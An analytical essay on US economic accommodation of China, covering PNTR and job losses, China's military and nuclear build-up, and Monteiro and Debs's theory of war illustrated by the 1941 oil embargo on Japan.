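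In 2000, China's economy was worth about $1.2 trillion, and losing four-fifths of its American sales would have cost it about $80 billion a year. The loss would have been serious, though China could have made up some of it by selling to other countries or to its own people. Blocking those sales would also have invited retaliation against American exporters.

The United States clearly allowed China's export boom, because it could have raised tariffs and chose not to, but it is much harder to show that it caused China's rise. American demand made the boom larger, but China's own reforms created companies that could meet that demand, and other rich countries also bought Chinese goods. If Alessandria and colleagues are right, the United States made its most important decisions on trade with China long before the WTO agreement, when it opened its market in 1980 and then kept it open after Tiananmen.

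### The cost to American workers

American manufacturing employed around 18 million people for most of the period from 1965 to 2000. Between March 2001 and March 2007, it lost 18 percent of its jobs, or about 3 million. Its output kept growing after 2000, although more slowly than before.

Pierce and Schott used the same tariff gap as Handley and Limão to test whether permanent trade status had reduced manufacturing employment. If it had, industries with larger gaps should have lost more jobs after 2001. They compared employment across industries from 1990 to 2007, allowing for China's other reforms, the end of textile quotas, falling union membership and the collapse of the technology boom. An industry with a fairly large gap (40 percentage points) lost about 8 percent more of its jobs than one with a fairly small gap (23 points). On average, the policy reduced manufacturing employment by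 about 14 percent compared with a hypothetical industry with no gap.

The method compares industries with one another, so it misses anything that helped or hurt all of them equally. Pierce and Schott say it cannot show what share of the total loss came from the policy, so the result does not mean that the law destroyed 14 percent of American factory jobs.

Their best check compares the United States with the European Union, where China's status did not change. If new technology or rising Chinese productivity had caused the American losses, the same industries should have shrunk in Europe. They found no such pattern. This makes a worldwide cause unlikely, but it does not answer the objection from Alessandria and colleagues. The tariff gap measures both the American tariff cut of 1980 and the American threat of the 1990s, and there is no reason to expect either to have affected European jobs.

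In the published version of *Trade Policy Dynamics* (2025), Alessandria, Khan and colleagues report that the industries with the largest tariff cuts in 1980 have lost workers steadily since then, and that the losses did not speed up when China joined the WTO. Pierce and Schott found no clear link between the tariff gap and employment until after 2001. The two studies disagree about when the losses began, and so about which American decision to blame.

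The best-known estimate of the total damage avoids this dispute by measuring the effect of growing Chinese imports, whatever caused the growth. It comes from a 2013 study by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, the economists behind the idea of a "China shock". Pierce and Schott report that the study attributed 26 to 55 percent of the fall in American manufacturing employment from 2000 to 2007 to imports from China. That is roughly 1 to 2 million jobs, if manufacturing had about 18 million at the start. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how much of the increase in imports came from changes inside China and how much from American demand.

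Even if the high figure is right, almost half of the decline had other causes. It also does not follow that refusing permanent status in 2000 would have saved 2 million jobs, since many of those imports would have come anyway.

### How losses at home can end the policy

Americans as a whole gained something from the tariff decision. Handley and Limão estimate that it lowered the prices of traded goods by about 0.5 percent, which was worth as much to consumers as a permanent cut of 13 percentage points in tariffs on Chinese goods. But a family that spent $10,000 a year on traded goods would have saved only about $50 and probably never noticed, while a worker whose factory closed lost a whole income and had a rough idea of whom to blame.

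This imbalance makes accommodation politically fragile, because the people who benefit have little reason to defend it and the people who lose have a strong reason to vote against it. The division was already visible in 2000, when organised labour fought the bill and nearly two-thirds of House Democrats opposed it. Factory employment fell sharply in the years just after China joined, so voters could easily connect the two, even if economists later traced much of the trade growth to 1980.

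In 2018 the United States raised tariffs on many Chinese goods to between 10 and 25 percent. Alessandria and colleagues noted in a 2022 summary of their research, also called *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, that President Biden had largely kept the increases. China still had its permanent status, but this had not prevented a new president from raising tariffs another way.

None of these studies shows that lost factory jobs caused the new tariffs. The government also had complaints about Chinese subsidies and technology theft, and it might have acted on those alone. Still, job losses made it easier to win support for a tougher policy. A dominant state that wants to keep tolerating a rival's growth would do well to spend some of the gains on the workers it harms.

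Monteiro's theory depends on a rising state trusting that tolerance will last, and this fragility makes it harder for the state to do so. Chinese leaders could see in 2000 that the bill would have failed if twenty of its supporters in the House had voted against it.

### The official verdict of 2018

In January 2018, shortly before the new tariffs, the US Trade Representative criticized the terms of China's entry into the WTO. According to The Japan Times' *Trump administration says U.S. mistakenly backed China WTO accession 2001* (2018), the Trump administration said in a report that those terms had failed to make China adopt an open, market-based trade policy, and that WTO rules "are not sufficient to constrain China's market-distorting behavior".

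USTR's *2017 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance* says that American policymakers had hoped the terms of China's WTO entry would dismantle its state-led policies. In 2001, USTR expected Chinese ministries to stop directing companies and described China's promises as enforceable.

China rejected the verdict. Hong Xiaodong, a senior official at its commerce ministry, complained that the report judged China by American law instead of WTO agreements (Xu, 2018, *Chinese Commerce Ministry Condemns US Report on China's WTO Compliance*). The ministry has also said that China fully kept its promises. A vice-minister quoted by China's State Council said the average tariff had fallen from 15.3 percent at entry to 7.4 percent.

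The two governments were partly talking about different things. Tariffs are published, so other countries can easily check whether China has cut them. It is much harder to prove that an official pressured a state-owned company to buy from a Chinese supplier. China could therefore keep its tariff promises while the state kept steering much of the economy.

Economic research gives some support to a different criticism of the verdict. If Alessandria and colleagues are right, American support for China's entry did little to increase Chinese exports, so withholding it would have protected few jobs. Handley and Limão estimate that this support increased exports much more, but also that it lowered prices for American consumers. Neither study tests the administration's main complaint, which was about how China runs its economy.

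The administration's wording also implies that better terms were available. American negotiators asked for more in 1999, including a general right for WTO members to suspend China's benefits. GAO reported that China strongly opposed this and few other members supported it. The United States gave it up, partly in return for the twelve-year protection against import surges. It also asked to keep quotas on Chinese textiles until 2010, but instead got protection against surges in textile imports until the end of 2008. Washington could have held out longer, but the other members also wanted access to China's market and had much less interest in delaying its entry.

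## Whether a richer rival builds a matching military

China's economy was worth about $1.2 trillion in 2000 and nearly $20 trillion in 2025. For most of that time the United States let it grow, so China's armed forces are the best available evidence of what an accommodated rival does with its wealth.

Monteiro expects that China will not balance further as long as the United States maintains defensive accommodation, but will arm faster if Washington abandons that policy. Layne and Beckley expect a richer China to arm either way. In Wohlforth and colleagues' roundtable, Beckley wrote that rising powers choose to expand where and when the costs and risks are low. He expected China to "redouble its efforts" if it closed the economic gap.

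The share of output that China spends on its military helps distinguish these views. If China already had all the forces it wanted, its economy could double while its military budget stayed the same, and the share would halve. If wealth drives military spending, the budget should grow at least as fast as the economy. If fear of containment drives it, the share should jump after Washington turns hostile.

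In an earlier debate, by Beckley's account, Monteiro stressed that China had kept its military spending at about 2 percent of output for decades, which he took as a sign of restraint. Beckley called the point trivial because 2 percent of a fast-growing economy buys more every year. China's defence budget had risen by 170 percent in the decade before he wrote.

### What China spends

SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm that tracks military spending, estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025 and the United States spent $954 billion, or 2.8 times as much. Since 2016, China's spending had grown by 62 percent after inflation and America's by 11 percent. These growth rates imply that the United States spent roughly four times as much as China in 2016.

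The latest narrowing of the spending gap exaggerates the trend. American military spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new money for military aid to Ukraine, which SIPRI includes in the American total.

China spent 1.7 percent of its output on the military in 2025, the same share as in 2016. Governments that feel newly threatened usually raise this share. Over the same period, Japan raised it from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, Germany from 1.1 to 2.3 percent, and Poland from 1.9 to 4.5 percent.

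China's published military budget omits much of its military spending. The US Department of War's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), puts total spending in 2024 at $304 billion to $377 billion, compared with an announced budget of $231 billion. But even the top of that range is about 2 percent of China's output. The military's share of output could have risen unnoticed only if unannounced spending had grown much faster than the announced budget.

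China may also be spending its money differently from the United States. The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. If that is right, China bought more new equipment than the United States even though its total military spending was less than a third as large. Much of the American budget goes on paying and operating forces around the world, so comparing total budgets overstates how fast the United States is adding weapons relative to China.

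### The nuclear build-up

In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 nuclear warheads and would double that number within a decade. By the end of 2024 China had roughly tripled the number. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* gives SIPRI's latest estimate as around 620. It also reports that by January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields in northern China.

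The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there from 620, China would have to add 75 to 95 a year, close to its pace in the early 2020s. Even the highest projection in Breaking Defense (2025), 1,500 warheads by 2035, would be less than a third of the 5,177 the United States had in 2025.

A bigger arsenal can be consistent with Monteiro's argument, because an accommodated state still needs enough weapons to strike back after a surprise attack. China had some reason to worry that it could not. Submarines are usually the hardest nuclear forces to find and destroy, but China's cannot hit the continental United States from the waters where they operate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025). In July 2026 China fired what was probably an older submarine missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific.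 *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that from waters near China this range covers Alaska and Hawaii but not the rest of the United States.

However, the Pentagon believes that Beijing also wants its nuclear weapons to keep the United States out of a conventional war, which goes beyond ensuring survival. Beckley feared something similar when he argued that nuclear deterrence could make smaller wars look safer.

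### Power near home and far away

China's military is strongest near its own coast. The Pentagon expects Chinese missile and air strikes to be effective as far as 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, and says they could seriously challenge American forces if China launched enough of them. Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines are all within that range.

China's ability to fight far from home is growing from a very low base. In 2000 it had no aircraft carriers and no overseas military bases. It commissioned its third carrier, the Fujian, in November 2025, Martin Chomsky reports in *U.S. Department of War report outlines Chinese military growth and security risks*. The Pentagon estimates that China will have nine by 2035, according to Army Times' *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025).

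| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending in 2025 | $336 billion | $954 billion |
| Nuclear warheads | About 620 | 5,177 |
| Aircraft carriers | 3, and perhaps 9 by 2035 | 11 |
| Overseas military facilities | A base in Djibouti and a joint centre in Cambodia | A worldwide network of bases |

In April 2025 Cambodia's prime minister and a Chinese military delegation opened a joint logistics and training centre at the Ream naval base. Both governments deny that China can station forces there, although two Chinese warships had been at the pier continuously before the opening. The Pentagon names twenty countries where China has probably considered a base, from Cuba to Vanuatu, and says the president of Gabon has confirmed Chinese interest in one there. In 2018 Toje thought China's leaders showed little interest in geopolitics beyond Asia, except perhaps in Africa. The Pentagon's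 list suggests wider interests now, although it is a list of possible bases rather than existing ones.

China also lacks much of what a long war overseas requires. The Pentagon says China's military has no systematic command structure for overseas operations and has not fought a war in decades. It almost certainly does not have enough military ships and aircraft to carry a large invasion force even to Taiwan, roughly 100 miles away, and shows no sign of greatly expanding its fleet of landing ships. It trains with civilian ferries to make up some of the shortfall.

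The evidence on long-range bombers is less certain. According to SIPRI, China's new H-20 bomber reached initial operational capability in 2025, but the Federation of American Scientists wrote the same year that it appeared to be delayed.

### Before and after 2018

The United States began to turn away from accommodation in 2018, when it imposed tariffs on China. In 2022 it added broad export controls on advanced AI chips. If American policy drives China's military effort, that effort should have sped up after these dates.

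| Year | China's military | American economic policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Starts naval patrols against pirates in the Gulf of Aden | Accommodation |
| 2012 | Commissions its first aircraft carrier | Accommodation |
| 2017 | Opens its base in Djibouti | Accommodation |
| 2018 | | Tariffs |
| 2019 | Commissions its second carrier and sets new goals for 2027 | Tariffs |
| About 2019 to 2020 | Begins to expand its nuclear arsenal much faster | Tariffs |
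| 2022 | | Tariffs and chip controls |
| 2024 | Adds fewer warheads than in previous years | Tariffs and chip controls |
| 2025 | Commissions its third carrier and makes its largest spending increase in a decade | Tariffs and chip controls |

The nuclear build-up fits Monteiro's prediction best. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024) dates the major expansion to the five years before early 2024, which puts its start just after the first tariffs. But the pace fell after the chip controls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the Pentagon believes warhead production has slowed after a rapid build-up since 2020. The slowdown may have had nothing to do with American policy. China has had delays with two reactors that could make plutonium for weapons, and Xi has purged much of its missile force's leadership.

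China's overall spending does not fit the prediction. The 170 percent increase that Beckley cited is about 10 percent a year, while SIPRI's 62 percent increase since 2016 is only about 5.5 percent a year. The two figures are not fully comparable, because SIPRI adjusts for inflation and Beckley does not say whether he did. Still, growth in China's military spending seems to have slowed along with its economy, and military spending did not rise as a share of output after 2018. Layne and Beckley can explain this more easily than Monteiro, because the budget seems to have depended mainly on China's wealth and little on American policy.

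The forces China would need for distant wars are a better test of Monteiro's theory than its total budget. China published no separate budget for those forces, but it commissioned its carriers in 2012, 2019 and 2025, and the pace did not obviously change after the tariffs. It had also begun its patrols off Africa and opened its only overseas base while the United States was still helping it grow. Monteiro could reasonably reply that three carriers and one base fall far short of matching American forces.

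If China added six carriers in the next ten years, it would be building them faster than before. But the buildup would come too late to settle whether wealth leads a rival to build a matching military, because by then China would be under more American pressure than in 2012 as well as richer.

### Why the timing settles so little

Even a sharp increase after 2018 would not prove that tariffs caused it. An aircraft carrier takes many years to design and build, so China must have planned the one it commissioned in 2019 well before the tariffs. For the same reason, if Chinese leaders decided in 2018 to match American forces around the world, many of the ships would still be under construction.

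A Chinese government that expected American tolerance to end also had reason to prepare while its economy was still growing quickly. The Pentagon says in a report that Beijing believes both American parties are committed to containing China's rise. In the same report, the Pentagon says it does not want to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China", but that promise does not bind the next administration.

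American leaders were looking ahead too, and some supported tariffs and technology controls because they feared what China's military would become. So the expected build-up helped cause the containment, though a graph showing when each began would make the tariffs look like the cause of the build-up.

Taiwan makes the test even harder. China claimed the island long before it grew rich, and its leaders would want forces able to take it even if the United States had never raised a tariff. The 2027 military goals they set in late 2019 include being able to win a war over Taiwan and having enough nuclear strength to restrain the United States. These goals could explain both the new missiles near the coast and the new warheads.

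Preparing for a conflict over Taiwan could explain some of the Chinese forces that seem meant for use around the world. In October 2024 China sent the carrier Liaoning to the east of Taiwan during an exercise that simulated a blockade. A carrier there could make it harder for American ships to come to Taiwan's aid, so a larger carrier fleet is not clear evidence that China wants to fight on other continents.

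A base on the Atlantic coast of Africa would be much better evidence, since it would be of little use in a war over Taiwan, though Beijing might want it only to protect its trade. The Pentagon thinks China is most interested in access along the sea routes it depends on, including the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Persian Gulf's oil passes. Mearsheimer expects these oil shipments to push China towards an ocean-going navy, so this motive would fit his theory well. Monteiro would mainly be concerned with whether the force grew large enough to challenge the American one.

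### Whether the American lead is too large to close

The primacists think China's reach is limited simply because the United States is too far ahead. Layne's review names Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth among those who think no state can hope to close the military and economic gap. Unlike Monteiro, they don't think American dominance depends on treating China well.

Beckley agrees partly with both sides. He argued in an earlier article that America's edge would endure, but he also expects China to build much larger forces if it catches up economically. In his view, American dominance depends on China's relative weakness, so helping China grow could be dangerous.

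The size of the gap depends on how one measures China's economy. SIPRI's figures for military spending and its share of output imply that, at market exchange rates, China's economy was about 64 percent as large as America's in 2025. (Because the shares are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 61 to 67 percent.) In 2000 it was about 12 percent. But many goods cost less in China, and most wages are lower. Adjusting for these differences with purchasing power parity, the International Monetary Fund estimates that China's economy was roughly 30 percent larger than America's in 2025.

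China pays its soldiers and shipbuilders in its own currency, so market exchange rates understate what its military budget can buy. Adjusting the whole 2025 budget for average Chinese prices raises it from $336 billion to about $680 billion. The adjusted figure is probably too high, because advanced weapons such as stealth fighters are not as cheap in China, relative to prices elsewhere, as everyday services such as haircuts.

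That difference greatly affects how soon China could match American military spending. The estimates below assume that American spending keeps growing at about 1.2 percent a year after inflation, its average rate since 2016.

| Assumption about China | When its yearly spending matches America's |
|---|---|
| $336 billion, growing 3.5 percent a year | About 2070 |
| $336 billion, growing 5.5 percent a year, as since 2016 | About 2050 |
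| $336 billion, growing 7.4 percent a year, as in 2025 | Early 2040s |
| $680 billion, growing 5.5 percent a year | About 2033 |

The slowest of the market-rate cases may well be the most realistic. The Pentagon cites forecasts that China's economic growth will slow to between 3 and 4 percent by 2030, and if the military's share of output stays constant, growth in its budget will slow too. On that path, Brooks and Wohlforth would be right that economic growth alone is not enough for a very long time.

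But China could match American military spending without further growth. At market rates, doing so in 2025 would have taken about 4.8 percent of its output, still well below the 7.5 percent that Russia spent. Adjusted for price differences, it would have taken only about 2.4 percent. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for China's restraint in military spending. This supports Monteiro's basic point that governments have to decide to turn wealth into military power.

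The argument that the lead is too large to close is stronger for things that take decades to build up. The United States has accumulated ships, bases, alliances and experience of distant wars over several generations, and China would still be behind in most of these even after its budget caught up. American alliances widen the gap. The members of NATO, together with Japan, South Korea and Australia, accounted for about 60 percent of the world's military spending in 2025, compared with China's 12 percent. Not all of them would join a war against China, but some would provide the kind of bases that China has yet to secure.

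However, China builds more commercial ships than any other country and has the capacity to produce large numbers of warships. Primacists have good reason to expect China to take a long time to match the United States worldwide, but much less reason to think it never could.

### What the United States has lost so far

China's total output already exceeds that of the United States when adjusted for price differences. At market exchange rates, the United States is still well ahead, and China has not been closing the gap steadily. Mearsheimer put China's wealth at 70 percent of America's in 2021, somewhat above the figure for 2025.

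In East Asia the United States can no longer operate near China without serious risk, but whether it has lost control of the region is less clear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the United States has used up so much of its weapons stockpile that it can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Yet the Pentagon thought that in 2024 China's leaders were unsure whether their forces could take the island if the United States intervened. Such doubt can deter an attack even when American stocks are low. Washington could also fix the shortage by building more weapons, and the shortage is weak evidence about the effects of letting China grow.

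So far, China has not come close to matching America's ability to fight around the world. After the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, American forces fought them. China did not use its nearby base in Djibouti, and talked privately with the Houthis to keep its own merchant ships safe. Beijing may simply have preferred to let the United States bear the burden of the fighting.

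## Whether holding back a rival's growth leads to war

Older cases are more informative about whether economic containment is dangerous than China's recent build-up, which cannot settle the question. In July 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and less than five months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

In *An Economic Theory of War* (2018), Monteiro and his colleague Alexandre Debs use cases like this to build a theory of why a weaker state would fight a much stronger one over access to resources and markets. Such a war is harder to explain when the weaker state is catching up, as Japan was when its economy grew from 15 percent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940. A state in that position would seem to have strong reason to wait, and most theories of rising powers predict that the declining state will be the one to attack early.

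### A challenger that cannot keep what it produces

The model has a dominant state, which Monteiro and Debs call the hegemon, and a weaker state, the challenger. The challenger first decides how much to invest in its economy. Once the investment produces output, the dominant state proposes how to divide it, and the challenger accepts or goes to war. If the challenger accepts, the dominant state can still take more, for example through tariffs or sanctions.

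The challenger therefore must invest before it knows how much of the return it will keep. Economists call this a hold-up problem. For example, a company that has built a steel mill cannot easily turn it back into cash, so whoever controls its supply of iron ore can demand a large share of the profits.

Both states would be better off if the dominant state could commit to taking little, because the challenger would invest more and there would be more to share. But the challenger can't rely on such a promise, because once it has invested, nothing stops the dominant state from using the strength it already has to take more. In the earlier bargaining example, the rising state was the one that could not credibly promise restraint in using its future strength.

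How much the challenger keeps depends on how well it could fight. The dominant state offers just enough to prevent a war, so a challenger with a 60 percent chance of winning keeps about 60 percent of its output. (Strictly, it keeps a little less, because the dominant state also takes a fixed amount equal to what a war would cost the challenger. The figures below leave this out.)

Suppose output is 20 times the square root of investment, and each unit of investment costs 1. A state that kept all its output would invest 100 and produce 200, for a net gain of 100. Investing more would reduce the net gain, because each further unit would add less than 1 to output.

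A challenger with a 0.6 chance of winning considers only its own share, so it stops investing at 36. It produces 120, which leaves the two states a joint gain of 84 after the investment is subtracted. A challenger with a 0.2 chance invests only 4 and produces 40, for a joint gain of 36. Full investment would have brought a joint gain of 100, so the waste is 16 in the first case and 64 in the second.

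| Challenger's chance of winning | Investment | Output | Joint gain after costs | Waste | Dominant state's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 40 | 36 | 64 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 120 | 84 | 16 | 48 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 160 | 96 | 4 | 32 |

### When peace wastes more than war costs

Now suppose there are two periods that count equally. A war in the first period costs the two sides a combined 20 per period, or 40 in total. The winner keeps everything from then on. Because nobody is left to take its output, it invests the full 100 in the second period and gains 100.

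War does not change what the first period produces, because the challenger has already made that investment. The states therefore compare the cost of war with the waste that peace would bring in the second period. If the waste is more than 40, they would have more between them after a war than under any peaceful bargain, so no offer can satisfy both. In this example, war occurs if the challenger's chance of winning will be below about 0.37. At 0.2, peace would waste 64, so the states fight, while at 0.6 it would waste only 16, so they stay at peace.

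A low chance of victory makes war less attractive to the challenger, but it also leaves the challenger unable to protect its earnings in peacetime. Monteiro and Debs argue that the second effect can be larger. Rising does not help a challenger that will still be weak afterwards. A state whose chance of victory is about to double from 0.1 to 0.2 is rising quickly, but it will still be well below the dividing line.

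In Monteiro and Debs's model, either state may declare war when no bargain is possible, so the condition for war cannot by itself explain why Japan attacked the United States rather than the other way around.

In the model, the economy also does equally well whichever side wins. If the dominant state wins, it invests the full 100 itself and collects the 100 gain. This is reasonable for colonial conquest, which Monteiro and Debs mention as another use for their theory, but the United States did not fight Japan to own its factories.

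The result depends heavily on this assumption. If a defeated challenger's economy were worth nothing to the dominant state, no challenger in the example, weak or strong, would go to war. At a 0.2 chance of winning, war would bring the two states an average of 20 in the second period, before counting the cost of fighting, compared with 36 in peace. War would return at 0.2 only if the dominant state got more than 70 from the conquered economy.

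### Why tolerance can run out

The dominant state does not always want to keep its rival poor. When the challenger's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the dominant state's share of output falls from 80 to 50 percent, but total output grows from 40 to 100, so the amount it receives rises from 32 to 50. If the challenger's chance then rises to 0.8, output grows to 160, but the dominant state gets only 20 percent of it and again receives 32.

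In this example, a selfish dominant state should welcome its rival's growth until the two are evenly matched and then try to stop it. The United States has roughly followed this pattern with China, supporting its growth for decades before imposing tariffs and technology controls. The match is only approximate, because nobody knows either country's chance of winning a war, and American policy also changed for other reasons.

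The result poses a problem for Monteiro's own advice to accommodate. A Chinese official who accepted the argument he made with Debs would expect the United States to stop tolerating China's growth once that growth began to hurt the United States more than it helped, even if American policy never depended on an election.

Monteiro and Debs also consider the case where growth makes the challenger stronger. The dominant state then has a reason to limit that growth while it still can. A challenger whose growth is held back may fight, so the dominant state's fear of a future rival can lead to war.

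The example also gives the challenger a motive to arm. Its net gain is 4 when its chance of winning is 0.2 and 25 when it is 0.5, so it would spend up to 21 on forces that raised its chance from 0.2 to 0.5. For a nuclear-armed state, keeping more of what it earns is a more convincing motive than the threat to survival in Monteiro's earlier theory.

### Japan in 1940 and 1941

Japan is the theory's main historical example. According to Bonfatti and O'Rourke's *Growth, Import Dependence, and War*, just before the war it produced only about a fifth of the crude oil and a sixth of the iron ore it used. The United States was its largest supplier of oil.

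Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States responded by gradually restricting trade. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) traces the steps. In January 1940 Washington withdrew from its commercial treaty with Japan. In July it banned exports of high-octane aviation fuel and certain grades of steel and scrap iron. It extended the ban to all scrap iron by September, to iron ore and steel by December, and to copper and several other metals in January 1941.

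Most oil kept flowing to Japan, however. Yost, a State Department official, calculated in the spring of 1941 that the department had licensed about 9.2 million barrels of gasoline for Japan since the previous July (*Memorandum by the Assistant Chief of the Division of Controls (Yost)*). This was more than twice what Japan normally imported in a year from all sources before the war. Most of it was good enough for aircraft or could easily be made so, though the public believed such exports had stopped. The department had also licensed 22 million barrels of crude oil.

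*Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* explains why the United States kept selling oil to Japan. The armed forces had advised that the country was not ready to fight in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once. An embargo might drive Japan to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, which had been nearly defenceless since Germany occupied the Netherlands. Continuing the sales bought time to strengthen American bases in the Philippines and elsewhere, and made an embargo look safer later. Bacon thought that Germany's attack on the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond to an embargo by moving promptly against the Indies.

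In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the Indies. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. The White House (1941) announced that the order put all trade involving Japanese interests under government control. Officially, some oil could still go to Japan. *No Oil for Japan* (1941), a report in New Zealand's Nelson Evening Mail, described an American order that banned only fuel suitable for aircraft and limited other petroleum products to usual or pre-war quantities.

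In practice, no American oil went to Japan. Japanese buyers needed an export licence and a permit to spend their frozen dollars. By Record's account, officials who wanted a tougher policy, among them Dean Acheson at the State Department, turned down every request. Roosevelt had meant to keep some oil flowing so that he could threaten to stop it. When he learned in August that exports had ended, he let the ban stand. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was a deliberate result of American policy going back to the years after the First World War, not something the United States drifted into.

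Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil and had enough in stock for 18 to 24 months of normal use, or less if it fought a major campaign. In September the head of Japan's planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, told a conference attended by the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. Two months later Prime Minister Hideki Tojo warned that Japan might become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

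The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina and left its alliance with Germany and Italy. Japan decided instead to take the oil and other resources of Southeast Asia by force, and attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect that invasion.

Acheson later recalled the feeling in Washington that "no rational Japanese" could expect such an attack to bring anything but disaster. Some Japanese commanders agreed. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto opposed starting a war with so little chance of success, and expected a long one that would exhaust Japan's resources. But American officials considered only how badly Japan would do in a war. Monteiro and Debs point out that Japan's leaders were comparing war with a peace in which the United States could halt their economy whenever it wished.

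### How much the embargo explains

The strongest evidence against blaming American restrictions for the war is that Japan was already conquering its neighbours. It seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, while American companies were selling it all the oil it could pay for. The United States restricted Japan's economy to stop this expansion, and offered to resume trade if Japan gave up its conquests.

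Monteiro and Debs reply that no American government could bind itself to generous terms once Japan had withdrawn. Record describes the same worry among Japan's leaders, who feared that Washington would next demand Manchuria and even Korea. Their fear was understandable, but they had helped create the problem. They wanted an empire partly to escape dependence on American supplies, and the war in China had increased that dependence.

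It is also doubtful that more oil would have kept Japan at peace. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Japan would have used it to attack the Soviet Union, which was already struggling to survive the German invasion. In McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, he argues that Roosevelt kept the embargo to prevent this attack, knowing that it would draw Japan south. If Copeland is right, Japan would have gone to war even without the embargo, but against a different enemy and at a different time.

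Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers in that roundtable, suggested that it also mattered who led Japan. Political violence there, including assassinations, had helped bring to power men who preferred a war they would probably lose to giving up their country's rank. A different cabinet might have accepted the American terms. Record also gives pride as much weight as economics.

Still, the embargo explains the timing well. Japan lived with bans on scrap iron, steel and copper for a year, partly because, as Bonfatti and O'Rourke note, it had been stockpiling American materials since 1937. The oil ban, by contrast, set a deadline after which the navy could not fight. A rival's leaders have more reason to attack soon when a restriction steadily drains their military strength than when it slows their country's growth and leaves them time to look for other answers.

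Japan therefore fits the theory imperfectly. In the model, the challenger fights so that it can invest more in the long run, and no resource runs out. Japan's leaders talked mainly about being weaker the next year. That is the usual reasoning behind preventive war, except that the side expecting to decline was already the weaker one.

Monteiro and Debs also discuss Germany, which declared war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor. German growth in the 1920s had depended on American loans, which dried up after 1928. Hitler wanted an empire in Eastern Europe that would free Germany from such dependence. He took Roosevelt's 1937 speech about "quarantining" aggressors as a threat of economic war.

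The German case is much weaker than the Japanese one. The United States never imposed the quarantine, and in 1939 Roosevelt offered to discuss freer trade if Germany promised not to attack a list of other countries. By December 1941 the United States was arming Germany's enemies, and its navy had orders to fire on German warships in the western Atlantic. Hitler had plenty of reason to expect war with the United States, whatever he thought about access to American capital.

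### Expected trade and the fear of blockade

In his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*, Copeland argues that leaders care less about how much their country trades now than about how much they expect it to trade in future. Trade encourages peace when they expect it to continue and can lead to war when they expect to lose it.

In Copeland's example, a country produces 100 on its own and 110 with trade. If it specialises and then loses its trading partner, its output falls to 85, because it has let other industries go. Liberals usually count the 10 it gains from trade, while realists count the 15 it could lose. Copeland adds the two to get a dependence of 25. On these figures, a country that sees more than a 40 percent chance of being cut off would do better on average by never trading.

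Patrick Shea, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, objected that the country could rebuild its lost industries and get back to 100. Copeland answered that recovery takes years, and its rivals would keep growing in the meantime. Shea also thought that a state worried about future trade should attack before it loses its supplies, which Japan did not do. Copeland replied that states try diplomacy first. Japan went through three rounds of talks in 1941 and moved decisively toward war only in late November.

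Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test, because an attack before a cut-off and one months after it can both count as support. Fordham identified a more serious problem, which is that Copeland studied only periods of crisis and war between great powers. Copeland claimed support for his theory in 86.7 percent of these cases, but the sample excluded peaceful relationships, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896, so the figure cannot show how often states that fear losing trade stay at peace.

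Monteiro and Debs would add that a theory must explain where expectations come from. In their account, a challenger expects bad treatment when it has few resources of its own and the dominant state faces few rules. This gives their account an advantage over Copeland's theory, because an outsider can observe a country's oil supply and treaty rights more easily than its leaders' private forecasts.

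Bonfatti and O'Rourke examine a danger that exists even if nobody restricts trade in peacetime. A country usually needs to import more raw materials as it industrialises. If the dominant state's navy can stop those imports in a war, the country may become militarily weaker while its economy catches up.

Suppose that, relative to the leader, a rising state's economy grows by half while its domestic supply of raw materials halves. In the version of Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model where a blockade limits how much the state can arm, its chance of winning is proportional to the square root of the two multiplied together. The square root of 1.5 × 0.5 is about 0.87, so a 40 percent chance falls to about 35 percent. A state that expects this decline may prefer to fight now. Even if its chance of winning holds steady, the growing damage that a blockade would do to its consumers can also make it prefer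 to fight now.

A rising power might also invade a country that has the raw materials it needs. Bonfatti and O'Rourke interpret Japan's moves into Manchuria, China and Southeast Asia this way. Conquest makes a blockade less effective, but it can also provoke the leading power into attacking, because a fast-growing rival that no longer fears a blockade is much more dangerous.

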